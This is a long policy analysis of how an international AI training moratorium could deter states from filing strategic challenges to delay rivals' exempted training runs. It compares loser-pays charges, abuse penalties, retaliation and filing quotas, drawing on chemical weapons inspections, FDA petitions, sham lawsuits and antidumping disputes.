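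States could protect honest filers by letting the deciding body order a stay on its own authority when it finds serious evidence of danger. Neither side would then owe compensation for the delay. The members could compensate the respondent from a common fund, but a strategic filer that got past the body's first check could again delay its rival without paying.

The states would probably dispute the size of the charge. State A would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses, which could be much smaller or larger than State B's gain. One solution would be for State A to declare how much each day of delay would cost it when it applies for its exemption, and to pay a fee in proportion. If the fee were 1 percent of the declared cost of a 60-day delay, State A would pay $3 million for declaring $5 million a day. Declaring a higher amount would protect it better against challenges but increase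 the fee.

### Rich states, poor states and unpaid bills

A $310 million charge equals less than half an hour of spending by the US federal government, but more than a tenth of a year's spending for a country with an annual budget of $3 billion. Even a small chance of losing that much could stop the smaller country's finance minister from approving a good case.

Shavell describes this effect for plaintiffs with little money. In one of his examples, a plaintiff with $5,000 in savings needs about a 13.5 percent chance of winning to sue under the American rule, while someone who cared only about the average result would need 10 percent. The British rule should discourage plaintiffs with little money even more, because it widens the financial gap between winning and losing.

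States could scale the charge to national income, as the UN does with its membership dues. That would keep small countries in the system, but a great power could ask a poor ally to file on its behalf at the lower rate. The deciding body could limit the discount to countries that file alone and rarely, though it would still struggle to detect secret arrangements.

Collecting the money may be harder than setting the amount. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion in damages and $60 million toward their legal costs. Russia refused, and the shareholders spent the next decade pursuing its assets through the courts of several countries. Courts often recognize such awards, but national laws protect embassies, military equipment and most other government property from seizure.

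A deposit avoids much of this trouble. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in 1981 to settle claims after the hostage crisis, they put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account to pay successful American claimants. Iran agreed to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid claimants reliably while the money lasted, but Iran later let the balance fall below the minimum, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its obligation to refill it.

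Members of a moratorium could likewise pay deposits when they join, before anyone knows who will file against whom. If a filer lost, the deciding body would deduct the charge from the filer's deposit and suspend the filer's right to request further stays until the balance was restored. This would work best if the deciding body were independent, because the MIRI draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China block a deduction from its own deposit.

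A loser-pays rule also requires a formal dispute that one side can lose. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector can cause delay by withholding a signature. To charge for that delay, the parties would first have to set a deadline for signing and treat a missed deadline as a formal challenge.

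## Penalties for abusive requests, and the risk of silencing honest ones

A loser-pays rule charges every state whose challenge fails, whereas a penalty for abuse applies only if the deciding body finds the challenge baseless or its purpose improper. In principle, an honest state can then lose without paying anything, but the deciding body has to tell honest failures from abusive ones.

Suppose the penalty, F in the formula for the filer's gain, is $100 million, and the deciding body would recognize one in ten of State B's failed challenges as abusive, so that q is 0.1:

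G = 1 × [$5m × 60 + 0.1 × $500m − 0.9 × (0.1 × $100m)] − $5m − 0 = $336m

The penalty reduces State B's gain by only $9 million. To remove the gain entirely, the penalty would have to exceed $3.8 billion. If the body recognized every abusive challenge, $383 million would be enough, as with a loser-pays charge. A penalty's effect depends heavily on q, the probability that the body recognizes an abusive challenge. Treaties, regulators and courts offer some evidence of how high q is likely to be.

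### Inspection requests under two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires members to refrain from "unfounded inspection requests, care being taken to avoid abuse."

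The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention." It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31. The requesting state and the inspected state cannot vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses this default. Under the treaty, as reprinted in Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), an inspection needs at least 30 votes on a 51-member Council, which must decide within 96 hours.

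| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does not act | The inspection proceeds | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible cost to an abusive requester | Some or all of the cost of the inspection | The cost of preparations |
| Other penalties named for abuse | None | Suspension of the right to request inspections and of the right to sit on the Council |

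Under the chemical weapons treaty, a request goes ahead if 11 Council members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a report on a workshop of 28 experts, Tucker (2002) calls a vote to block an inspection extremely unlikely. Many Council representatives worked in Brussels rather than The Hague, so it was uncertain whether enough of them could meet within 12 hours.

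The Council can also look for abuse after a chemical weapons inspection. It reviews the inspectors' report and, if it finds abuse, considers whether the requesting state should bear any of the cost. The report gives the Council more evidence than it could gather in 12 hours, but an inspection that finds nothing does not prove that the request was abusive, because the inspected state may have moved the weapons.

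The test-ban treaty's listed penalties apply if the Council rejects a request, or ends an inspection early, because it considers the request frivolous or abusive. A state isn't penalized just because its request fails to get 30 votes. This protects honest states, but it also makes it easy for an abusive state to defend itself, since members can vote against an inspection for many reasons. The Council makes most substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority of all members. If that rule applies to penalties, punishing a requester takes 34 votes, four more than approving an inspection.

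Nobody has tested these penalties, because the treaty is not in force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Neither treaty provides for compensating the inspected state, which is more reasonable for a chemical plant than it would be for a training run. A chemical weapons inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it, and inspectors must intrude as little as possible. If each day of delay to State A's training run is worth $5 million to State B, an equally short inspection would gain State B at most $17.5 million, even if it stopped the run completely. A test-ban inspection can last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension, but it usually wouldn't stop a valuable project.

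A state might also request an inspection to learn its rival's secrets. In one British practice inspection, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The host confined the observer to a small room, so the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding something.

### Why states have never requested a challenge inspection

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the first 20 of those years, the organization carried out about 6,600 routine inspections of declared sites.

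The right still appeared unused in late 2026, when the OPCW was considering allegations that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon. Some members had asked for clarification under Article IX, according to a November report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) describes calls for an investigation, including from former OPCW officials, but no request for a challenge inspection.

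The formal penalty probably isn't why states held back. A large government would hardly worry about the bill for sending a few dozen inspectors abroad for several days, and the Council might not impose it.

One possible reason is fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States could have reduced this risk by making a joint request with its allies. It also predicts that the Council would block a baseless retaliatory request from Syria. Blocking a request takes 31 votes, however, and the same article says the Council would be very unlikely to reach that number against an American request. Syria's request would have gone ahead if just 11 members had opposed the block or failed to vote.

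States may also avoid requesting an inspection because they must explain the basis of their concern, which could expose an intelligence source. The United States said in 2000 that Iran was still making chemical weapons and had several thousand tons of chemical agent, but it never requested an inspection. Tucker suggested that Washington may not have wanted to reveal sensitive intelligence.

Even when a request rests on good evidence, inspectors may find that the site has been emptied. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them in. Inspectors may search trucks leaving the site but not personal cars. Laura Holgate, a former US official, warned that if inspectors went into Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW. A failed inspection could also embarrass the requesting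 state.

A request is also a public accusation. In 2002, US official John Bolton complained that some members treated the challenge process as "tantamount to an abuse of political power." China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, because under the treaty states only "should, whenever possible," try to clarify the matter first.

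Other channels probably explain a lot of this. The OPCW notes that members have instead asked for special missions, which it has carried out in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In July 2025, Ukraine asked the Council to set up an investigation of alleged Russian chemical attacks, according to a Reuters report reprinted by IDSA (2025), an Indian defense institute. Britain used its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* to press Sudan to publish the results of Sudan's own investigation.

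These channels do not cover every case. OPCW missions that investigate a chemical attack usually go to the place where it happened, while a challenge inspection can go to the factory that may have made the weapon. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria. They fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research center without first using their right to request a challenge inspection.

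The record gives some support to the worry about over-deterrence. Several governments had concerns serious enough to announce publicly, or even to justify air strikes, and still did not request an inspection. The penalty was so small that the record does not show it deterred them. This suggests that honest states may hold back even without a large fine, and that a large fine would add to already strong pressures against making a request.

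The lack of abusive requests is equally weak evidence that the penalty works. A chemical weapons inspection would disrupt a rival for only a few days, so states have had little reason to abuse the right to request one. They would have much more reason to abuse a challenge that could stop a training run for 60 days. The inspection right may also have discouraged some states from building chemical weapons, which a count of requests would not show.

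### Petitions against generic drugs

American drug companies have had a stronger incentive to cause delay. When the patents on a drug expire, competitors can sell cheap generic copies if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. The maker of the original can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to refuse approval or demand more tests. A petition can raise a real safety problem, but a few extra months without competition can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company.

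Since Congress changed the rules in 2007, the FDA may delay a generic drug because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 150 days, reduced from the original 180. It may reject a petition immediately if the main purpose is delay and the petition does not raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

The law professor Michael Carrier and his coauthor Carl Minniti studied petitions covered by these rules from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name drug makers filed 92 percent of them, and the FDA denied 92 percent. Companies filed 39 percent within six months of when a patent or another exclusive right expired, and the FDA denied almost all of these.

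Such a high denial rate suggests that many of the petitions were weak, but it overstates the problem. The FDA sometimes denies a petition without ruling on the science because the deadline arrives before the agency has finished reviewing the generic. Petitioners may also file late because of new information about the generic.

Despite these denials, the FDA appears not to have used its power to reject a petition for improper purpose in the first decade. To do so, the agency must show both that the petition raises no valid issue on its face and that the company mainly wanted delay. Once FDA scientists have established that a petition has no merit, the agency can simply deny it. Accusing the company of bad faith would add work and invite a lawsuit without getting the generic approved any sooner.

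In guidance published in 2019, the FDA listed signs that a company may have filed a petition mainly to delay a generic drug. They include waiting a long time after learning the relevant facts, filing just before a generic could be approved, repeating arguments the FDA had already answered, and asking for stricter standards than the company's own drug had to meet. The FDA said it would refer such petitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law.

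These signs would suit disputes over training runs because officials can check them without reading anyone's private correspondence. For example, if State B demands a safety test that it does not require for its own runs, officials can compare the demand with State B's own rules. State B could avoid suspicion by filing early and accepting the same test at home, but then its challenge would do less damage.

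American petitioners must also certify when they first learned the information they rely on, name anyone paying them to file, and include any unfavorable information they know. Requiring a similar statement from states would make it riskier for them to hold evidence until the week before a run or to file secretly for an ally. The requirement would deter them only if someone could later prove the statement false.

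According to the FTC, the drug company ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three court cases from 2006 to 2012 to keep generic copies of its antibiotic Vancocin off the market. In April 2012, the FDA rejected its arguments and approved three generics on the same day. The FTC sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether ViroPharma's petitioning was abusive. They ruled that the alleged conduct had ended years earlier and that the FTC had not shown it was about to happen again.

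The 2007 law's limit on delay has probably done more to curb abusive petitions than its penalty for bad faith. The FDA has told Congress that petitions have delayed few approvals since then, although answering them takes staff time. Critics reply that the FDA often approves a generic at about the time it answers the petition, which suggests some petitions still cause delay. In the running example, removing the stay would cut State B's gain to $45 million, while a $100 million penalty with a one-in-ten chance of detection would leave it at $336 million.

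### An abusive challenge that was right

In March 2021, a jury ordered the chip maker Intel to pay VLSI Technology $2.18 billion for infringing two patents, including $675 million for one of them. Intel had already asked the US patent office to review the patents, but the office refused on discretionary grounds. Weeks after the verdict, a new company called OpenSky Industries appeared. It challenged the $675 million patent with a petition that copied much of Intel's, and the patent office opened a review.

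OpenSky made no competing product and had no obvious interest in the patent. It tried to get money from both sides. In an email to VLSI's lawyers, it offered, in return for payment, to undermine its own case by making sure its expert witness did not appear for questioning.

In October 2022, Kathi Vidal, then director of the patent office, ruled that OpenSky had abused the process. OpenSky had refused to hand over documents about its purpose, so Vidal assumed the documents would have counted against it. She later ordered OpenSky to pay about $413,000 of VLSI's legal fees, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $675 million at stake.

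Vidal did not end the review despite OpenSky's improper motive, because the petition made a strong case against the patent. Intel had joined the review and took over from OpenSky. In May 2023, the office's judges agreed with the petition's argument and found the challenged patent claims invalid.

States could also consider an abusive filer's evidence even while penalizing the filer. If State B used a challenge to extort a trade concession but had found a real danger in State A's training data, the deciding body could penalize State B and still inspect the training run. Dismissing the challenge as punishment would leave the public at risk. A rule that automatically dismissed abusive challenges would also let a respondent avoid inspection by provoking or bribing a filer into misconduct.

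The OpenSky case also shows that proving a motive can take a lot of luck, since the company put its offer in writing and sent it to the other side. A government is unlikely to do that and would probably refuse to hand over cabinet papers or intelligence reports. If the deciding body treated every refusal as evidence of bad faith, it would punish states that were protecting a genuine source.

### Lawsuits meant to harm a competitor

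American antitrust law normally protects a company that sues a competitor, because people have a constitutional right to ask the government for help. Sham lawsuits are an exception, and the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for them in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993).

The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. If it is, the court then asks whether the company wanted to harm a competitor through the process of the lawsuit rather than its outcome. This motive is close to Staiger and Wolak's definition of a process filer.

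The case began when Columbia and other film studios sued a hotel that rented movies to its guests. The studios lost, and the hotel accused them of bringing a sham lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected the accusation because the studios had reasonable grounds to think they might win, which made their motive irrelevant.

This order protects honest filers well. A company with a plausible case does not have to defend its private reasons for suing, and its competitor cannot search its files for embarrassing emails. But the test would miss many strategic challenges. State B's 10 percent chance of winning might make its challenge reasonable, even though most of its expected gain comes from delay.

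The test was used more successfully in a dispute over drug patents. If a generic company asks for approval and disputes a patent, the patent's owner can sue, which automatically delays approval for up to 30 months. In 2011, the companies behind the testosterone treatment AndroGel sued two generic competitors, Teva and Perrigo. The FTC later argued that both lawsuits were shams. A federal judge agreed and in 2018 ordered AbbVie and its partner Besins to give up $448 million in profits.

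The judge inferred the motive to cause delay without an email admitting it, reasoning that the cases were weak and that the lawyers who approved them were so experienced that they must have known they would lose. In 2020, an appeals court upheld this finding for the Perrigo lawsuit but decided that the Teva lawsuit was not baseless. It also canceled the $448 million payment because the law the FTC had relied on did not authorize it.

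The courts took nine years to agree that one lawsuit was a sham, and they disagreed about the other. A dispute over a training run would rest on a prediction about what an unfinished model might do, rather than on a patent. Experts often disagree about such predictions, so a deciding body would find it even harder to call one baseless.

### Counting failed challenges

Some penalties depend on the number of failed cases rather than the filer's motive. In California, a court can declare people vexatious litigants if they have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves. They may then need a judge's permission to file again. Under a 1996 federal law, prisoners generally lose the right to sue without paying the filing fee up front once courts have dismissed three of their cases as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient.

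A count of lost challenges is quick to apply and hard to dispute, and it does not require one government to accuse another of lying. But it can punish a state that was merely unlucky, and it lets a strategic filer use up its allowance of losses. Suppose a state may keep filing until it has lost three challenges. The table shows how many it can expect to file if each has the same chance of success.

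| Filer | Chance of winning each challenge | Expected challenges before the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| State B | 10% | 3.3 |
| Honest state with uncertain evidence | 30% | 4.3 |
| Honest state with strong evidence | 70% | 10 |

If each challenge took 60 days, State B could delay its rival by a total of 200 days, nearly as long as the average American lead of seven months, and gain about $1.15 billion before losing its rights. The honest state with uncertain evidence would get only one more challenge than State B. If only a few exempted runs take place each year, the penalty might come too late to matter.

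A suspension also has little effect on a state that wants only delay. It takes away future challenges, which leaves State B no worse off than if it had never filed. State B would save its challenges for the runs it most wanted to stop. Suspension is a more serious threat to a state that fears a dangerous model and may need to object later.

American courts have sometimes looked at a series of lawsuits as a whole, without relying on a fixed number. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building Trades Council* (1994), a company accused labor unions of filing 29 sham cases. The unions had won 15, and the court found that this record did not fit a policy of suing regardless of merit. In *Waugh Chapel South v. United Food and Commercial Workers* (2013), unions had brought 14 legal challenges to a developer's shopping center and succeeded in at most one. The court let the developer's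 case against them continue.

Patterns like these are better evidence of motive than a single challenge, but they take time to develop. They also depend on which failures count. The prisoner rule excludes cases that lose at trial, which protects people who had a serious argument. States could similarly count only challenges that failed an early screen, or those containing a specific claim that inspectors found was false when made.

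Federal law makes an exception for prisoners in "imminent danger of serious physical injury." A moratorium would need an exception too, because a state with three failed challenges might be the first to discover a real threat. The exception would be useless if claiming danger were enough, since almost every challenger would claim it. A suspended state could instead keep the right to submit evidence and request an inspection, but lose the right to stop a run just by filing a challenge. If its evidence was convincing, the deciding body could order a stay.

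### How large a penalty honest states can bear

If the deciding body rarely detects abuse, only a very large fine will deter State B, and the body's mistakes then become expensive for everyone else. The table uses a fine of $3.9 billion, just enough to make State B's challenge unprofitable when q is 10 percent. As before, the honest filers value winning at $500 million and gain nothing from delay.

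| Filer | Chance of winning | Chance that a losing challenge is found abusive | Fine | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 10% | 10% | $100 million | $336 million |
| State B | 10% | 50% | $100 million | $300 million |
| State B | 10% | 10% | $3.9 billion | −$6 million |
| Honest filer | 70% | 5% | $3.9 billion | $287 million |
| Honest filer | 30% | 5% | $3.9 billion | $9 million |
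| Honest filer | 30% | 10% | $3.9 billion | −$128 million |

An honest filer with a 30 percent chance of winning stops filing if the deciding body would wrongly punish slightly more than 5 percent of its failed requests. A cautious government might stop at a lower rate. Better detection of abuse helps honest states because it allows a smaller fine and makes them less likely to be fined by mistake.

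Who the judges are matters as much as how accurate they are. A council of states may find a challenge abusive because most members are allies of the respondent. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself. The test-ban treaty allows its members to be suspended, but suspending either power from the MIRI draft's Council would leave its rival in sole control of the agreement. A panel of independent judges would be less exposed to this problem, but the two powers would have to accept its rulings.

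## Reciprocity: restraint, retaliation and when each prevails

Retaliation doesn't require a judge. If State B delays State A's training run, State A can delay State B's next one, and neither has to prove a motive. In the running example, State B pays nothing if it loses the challenge, so retaliation alone would have to cost it $345 million to make the challenge unprofitable.

### The condition for restraint

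Suppose two states each apply for one exempted run per round, and each decides whether to challenge the other's. When a state files a challenge, it gains g and the respondent loses l. If both file, each ends the round with g − l, which is a loss when l is larger than g. In a single round both would file anyway, because filing adds g to a state's result whatever the other does.

Repetition can change this. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next round, meaning how much it cares about a dollar gained or lost then compared with a dollar now. Suppose also that the first challenge ends restraint for good. A state that breaks the peace gains g now and g − l in every later round, for a total of

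g + d(g − l) / (1 − d)

A state that holds back gets zero. Holding back is at least as good when the total above is zero or less, which simplifies to

d ≥ g / l

If g is $345 million and l is $500 million, both states hold back as long as d is at least 0.69. If rounds are a year apart, a state might value next year's money at 95 percent of today's and see an 80 percent chance of another round. Its d is then 0.76, and it holds back because filing would gain it $345 million but lead to later losses that it values at about $491 million. If it sees only a 70 percent chance of another round, d falls to 0.67, the later losses are worth about $308 million, and it files.

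Instead of threatening permanent hostility, State A could threaten to challenge one of State B's runs in return and then stop, provided State B accepts the reply without filing again. With a weight of 0.76, that single reply costs State B $380 million in today's terms, which is still enough, and the condition is again g/l. A limited reply is also safer when some challenges are honest. If a real problem came up in one round out of five, permanent retaliation would end restraint after five rounds on average.

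### Three ways the threat fails

In a pure race, delaying one state helps the other by the same amount, so the gain from a challenge (g) equals the loss from being challenged (l). Restraint would then require a state to give the next round a weight of 1, caring about it exactly as much as this one. Legal costs lower the required weight slightly. State B's challenge would gain it $345 million after a $5 million filing cost, while State A would lose $360 million, including $10 million for its defense. The required weight is then 345/360, or about 0.96, which few governments would reach.

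A challenge hurts the respondent more than it helps the filer when the respondent's model has uses outside the race. A stay on State A's drug-discovery model, for example, also delays new medicines for its patients, and State B gains nothing from that delay. Reciprocity should therefore protect medical and scientific runs better than runs whose main value is staying ahead.

The threat of retaliation also fails to deter a state with few runs of its own. If State B applies for an exemption in only half of the rounds, retaliation costs it an average of $250 million a round, which is less than it gains by filing. It would then file however much it valued future rounds. A state with no exempted runs could file without fear of retaliation in kind.

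Finally, a state may expect the contest to end soon. If State B's leaders see an even chance that one side will have a decisive lead by next year, the weight they give to future rounds drops to about 0.48 and they file. A fixed end date for the moratorium would cause a similar problem. Both states would file in the last round because they would no longer fear a reply, so neither would gain by holding back in the round before. Drafters could avoid this by tying the end of the moratorium to safety conditions whose timing nobody can predict.

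### Evidence that the threat restrains filers

Blonigen and Bown (2003), in *Antidumping and retaliation threats*, tested this logic on US antidumping petitions from 1980 to 1998. A company that files a petition chooses which countries to name, so the economists could compare the countries named with those left out. For each petition, they listed every country that supplied at least 3 percent of US imports of the product. This gave 2,015 potential targets, and petitioners named 638 of them.

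They measured a petitioner's exposure as the share of US exports of the product that went to the country in question, counting it only if that country had an antidumping law to retaliate with. They also controlled for the country's share of US imports and its sales growth. Raising the exposure from 6 percent to 20 percent, a typical variation in the data, cut a country's chance of being named from 42 percent to 38 percent.

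The effect was larger when exposure included exports from the whole industry instead of the single product. By that measure, a typical rise in exposure cut the chance by 20 to 28 percent. A company that makes steel sheet probably worries about its exports of other steel products too.

The estimate may be too low because it covers only filed petitions and so misses any industries that fear of retaliation kept from petitioning at all. But an industry with large exports to a country may also own factories there or buy parts from it, which would give it other reasons not to petition against that country.

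Small countries get much less protection from this. Bown, Hoekman and Ozden (2003) note that developing countries are typically too small to make a credible threat of retaliation. The capacity to retaliate also matters after a duty is in place. Bown (2005), in *Trade Remedies and World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement*, found that it helped explain which WTO members contested American trade remedies imposed between 1992 and 2003.

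### Evidence that retaliation multiplies cases

Other economists have found that countries respond to antidumping cases by filing their own. Thomas Prusa and Susan Skeath studied filings around the world from 1980 to 1998 and found that about half were against countries that had previously filed against the country bringing the case. In 1994, for example, fewer than 5 percent of the countries supplying South Africa had ever brought a case against it, yet 11 of its 15 cases were against those countries.

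Some of this pattern may not be retaliation. Countries that file many antidumping cases also tend to be large exporters, and nearly all such cases target large suppliers. Prusa and Skeath's test could not separate the two explanations. Feinberg and Reynolds (2008) add in *Friendly Fire?* that the measure counts any earlier case, however old, whereas a tit-for-tat strategy calls for a prompt response.

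Feinberg and Reynolds therefore looked for retaliation within a year. They had already found, in *The Spread of Antidumping Regimes and the Role of Retaliation in Filings* (2006), that retaliation was a significant motive for the growth in filings after 1995. In the later study, they examined why 39 WTO members did or did not file against particular American industries from 1996 to 2003. The chance of a filing in any one year was under 2 percent. It almost doubled, rising by about 1.5 percentage points, if the United States had brought a case against the country in the previous year.

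The model predicts about 100 filings against American industries over the period, and 76 if there had been no American antidumping cases to retaliate against. The effect came mostly from cases against chemical companies, and it was clear only among countries that had recently started using antidumping laws.

Feinberg and Reynolds also tested for deterrence directly. If countries feared American retaliation, those that sent a large share of their exports to the United States should have filed less often when American companies were filing many petitions. They found no such effect.

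Feinberg and Olson (2005), in *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection*, used a wider sample of 24 filing countries and 83 exporters. They found that a country was three times as likely to file an antidumping case against another that had filed against it the year before. But countries also filed more often in industries where they had promised to cut tariffs, so retaliation is only part of the reason antidumping spread.

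Feinberg and Reynolds (2016), in *How do countries respond to antidumping filings?*, found that countries that retaliated against an antidumping filing with a petition of their own were also more likely to bring a WTO dispute.

The two sets of results are compatible. A threat restrains others only if states sometimes carry it out, and Blonigen and Bown examine the choice of target, while Feinberg and Reynolds examine the later response. Neither effect dominates. Petitioners still named hundreds of countries that could retaliate, and three-quarters of the predicted filings against American industries would have happened without retaliation.

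Evidence from trade disputes may understate how well reciprocity would restrain governments. Feinberg and Reynolds found that countries retaliated against the United States in general rather than against the industry that had filed the antidumping petition, so the company that files often escapes the retaliation. An American steelmaker, for example, has little reason to care about a later case against American chemicals. A government that challenges a rival's training run, however, would know that its own runs would be challenged next.

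### China's record and the dispute over electric cars

China's antidumping rules expressly allow "corresponding measures" against countries that discriminate against Chinese exports. Osang and Warren (2018), in *Retaliatory Antidumping by China*, counted 1,045 cases against China from 1995 to 2015. China filed a case against the same country within a year of 162 of them, or 15.5 percent. It filed only 28 such cases, since one could fall within a year of several cases against China.

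China answered 47 percent of American cases and 36 percent of European ones, but none from Argentina, Peru, Australia or 11 others. It was more likely to reply to countries that sold it a lot, since it could hurt them more. The measure also counts coincidences as replies. China's reply rate to Japan was 67 percent, but Japan had brought only three cases. China brought 43 against Japan, presumably most of them for other reasons.

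A more recent exchange began in October 2023, when the European Union opened an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars. China opened three investigations of European food and drink over the next 11 months.

| Date | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Opens the electric car investigation | |
| January 2024 | | Opens an antidumping case on brandy |
| June 2024 | Announces provisional car duties | Opens an antidumping case on pork five days later |
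| August 2024 | Discloses its planned final duties | Opens a subsidy case on dairy the next day |
| October 2024 | Approves car duties of 7.8 to 35.3 percent | Demands deposits on brandy four days after the vote |
| July 2025 | | Sets brandy duties of 27.7 to 34.9 percent |
| December 2025 | | Sets pork duties of 4.9 to 19.8 percent |
| February 2026 | Accepts a minimum price in place of duties on one Volkswagen model built in China | Sets dairy duties of 7.4 to 11.7 percent |

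China said it was acting on complaints from its own producers, and its pork farmers were struggling with low prices. But the timing strongly suggests that the cases were related to the cars.

The threat did not stop the European duties, though it may have lost them some votes. Spain sells more pork to China than any other EU country. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, urged the EU to reconsider after visiting China in September 2024, and Spain abstained the following month. France, which makes cognac, voted for the duties. Ten countries voted in favor, five voted against and 12 abstained. The EU evidently thought protecting its carmakers outweighed the harm to its farmers and distillers.

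The dispute led to more cases but did not grow into a general trade war. Each side kept its duties but made them less costly for the other. China's final duties on pork and dairy were much lower than its provisional ones, which had reached 62.4 percent on pork and 42.7 percent on dairy. The main cognac houses avoided the brandy duty by agreeing to minimum prices. In January 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how carmakers could make similar offers.

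### When each power can block the other

Under the MIRI draft's mutual vetoes, reciprocity is almost the only restraint on the United States and China. Retaliation would also come much faster than in trade disputes. China took 18 months from opening its brandy case to imposing a final duty, while an inspector can retaliate by not signing the next form.

Frequent small runs give the two powers many chances to respond to each other, so each has more reason to consider the next round. Delaying one run near the ceiling gains little, but a government could delay 20 of them in response to one blocked exemption. The finding that companies fear retaliation against related products suggests that officials would take such a threat seriously.

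States can also retaliate outside the agreement. Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal with China. The same threat could protect a state with few training runs but important exports, but it could also spread a dispute over one training run to the rest of the relationship.

Two powers that start blocking each other may find it hard to stop. On the figures above, each loses $155 million a round while the blocking lasts, so both would like to return to restraint. But the one that signs first risks getting nothing back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar point about slowing AI development in general. Restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too, so an agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough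 to the cheater, that each side does better by complying.

An unsigned form is a poor signal because it could mean retaliation, honest doubt or bureaucratic delay. A government that guesses wrong may start a new round of blocking. A deadline and a requirement to give reasons would make the signal clearer. The two powers could also approve runs in pairs, with both signatures taking effect at the same time, so that neither has to go first.

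Scher and colleagues expect that the Council could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A new member with a veto but few training runs would have little to fear from retaliation. It could sell its vote or block runs on behalf of an ally. The two original members would then have to restrain it with trade or aid.

### When each power is too lenient

Reciprocity can also make states approve runs that they should stop. The honest filer in the earlier examples expects $345 million from a challenge if it has a 70 percent chance of winning, the same amount State B expects from its strategic challenge. Retaliation costly enough to deter State B would therefore deter the honest state too, because the respondent would retaliate whether or not the challenge had merit.

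Like a charge for losing, the threat of retaliation would not stop a state that feared a catastrophe from objecting, but it might deter one with moderate concerns. A government with its own exemption pending might choose not to start a dispute over a model that could help with cyberattacks, and the rest of the world would share the risk without having had a vote.

American antidumping decisions show a mild version of this leniency. Blonigen and Bown found that officials were 8 to 10 percent less likely to rule against a country when it bought a typically larger share of US exports and had previously brought a trade dispute against the United States. The effect appeared only from 1990, when the international system for settling antidumping disputes began issuing rulings. The officials were supposed to decide whether imports had harmed an American industry, which doesn't depend on the exporter's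 ability to retaliate.

Companies can use the threat of an antidumping case to sustain collusion. *Strategic Use of Antidumping Law to Enforce Tacit International Collusion* (Staiger and Wolak, 1989) models a domestic and a foreign company that tacitly avoid competing on price. In the model, introducing an antidumping law typically makes the collusion more successful, and the domestic company files only when demand is weak. Two AI powers could likewise keep their vetoes in reserve to protect an understanding that each will approve the other's exemptions.

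Outsiders would struggle to notice such an understanding because the agreement would appear to be running smoothly. A regular pattern of paired approvals would be a clue, but pairing is also a sensible way to end mutual blocking. The technical body's safety review is a partial check, but it works only if the Director-General is willing to refuse a run that both powers want.

Which failure is more likely depends on what the two governments want most. If each mainly wants to be ahead of the other, g is close to l, so they will tend to block. If each mainly wants its own models and thinks the danger is small, l is much larger than g, so they will tend to approve.

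### Filing quotas

A quota limits how many challenges a state may bring in a year, so each challenge leaves it with one fewer to bring later that year. This kind of quota would restrict the state filing the challenge, whereas the yearly cap on inspections in both drafts protects the state being inspected.

Suppose State A plans five exempted runs in a year, and State B would gain $345 million, $250 million, $150 million, $80 million and $40 million by challenging them. With no limit on challenges, State B challenges all five and gains $865 million. With a quota of two, it challenges the first two and gains $595 million. The quota protects three of the five runs but removes less than a third of State B's gain. It cannot protect the most valuable run, because State B would gain less by using that challenge on any other run.

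States could make a quota easier on honest filers by not counting successful challenges against it. Professional tennis used a similar rule for disputed line calls, letting players keep a challenge if they were right. If an extra challenge is worth $150 million, each one State B files would cost it an average of $135 million, because it loses nine times out of ten. An honest state with a 70 percent chance of winning would lose an average of $45 million.

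This resembles suspending a state after three losses, but the allowance renews every year, so a few unlucky challenges don't permanently bar a state from challenging. The allowance also limits mutual blocking. With two challenges each, neither state could hold up more than two of the other's runs a year unless its challenges succeeded.

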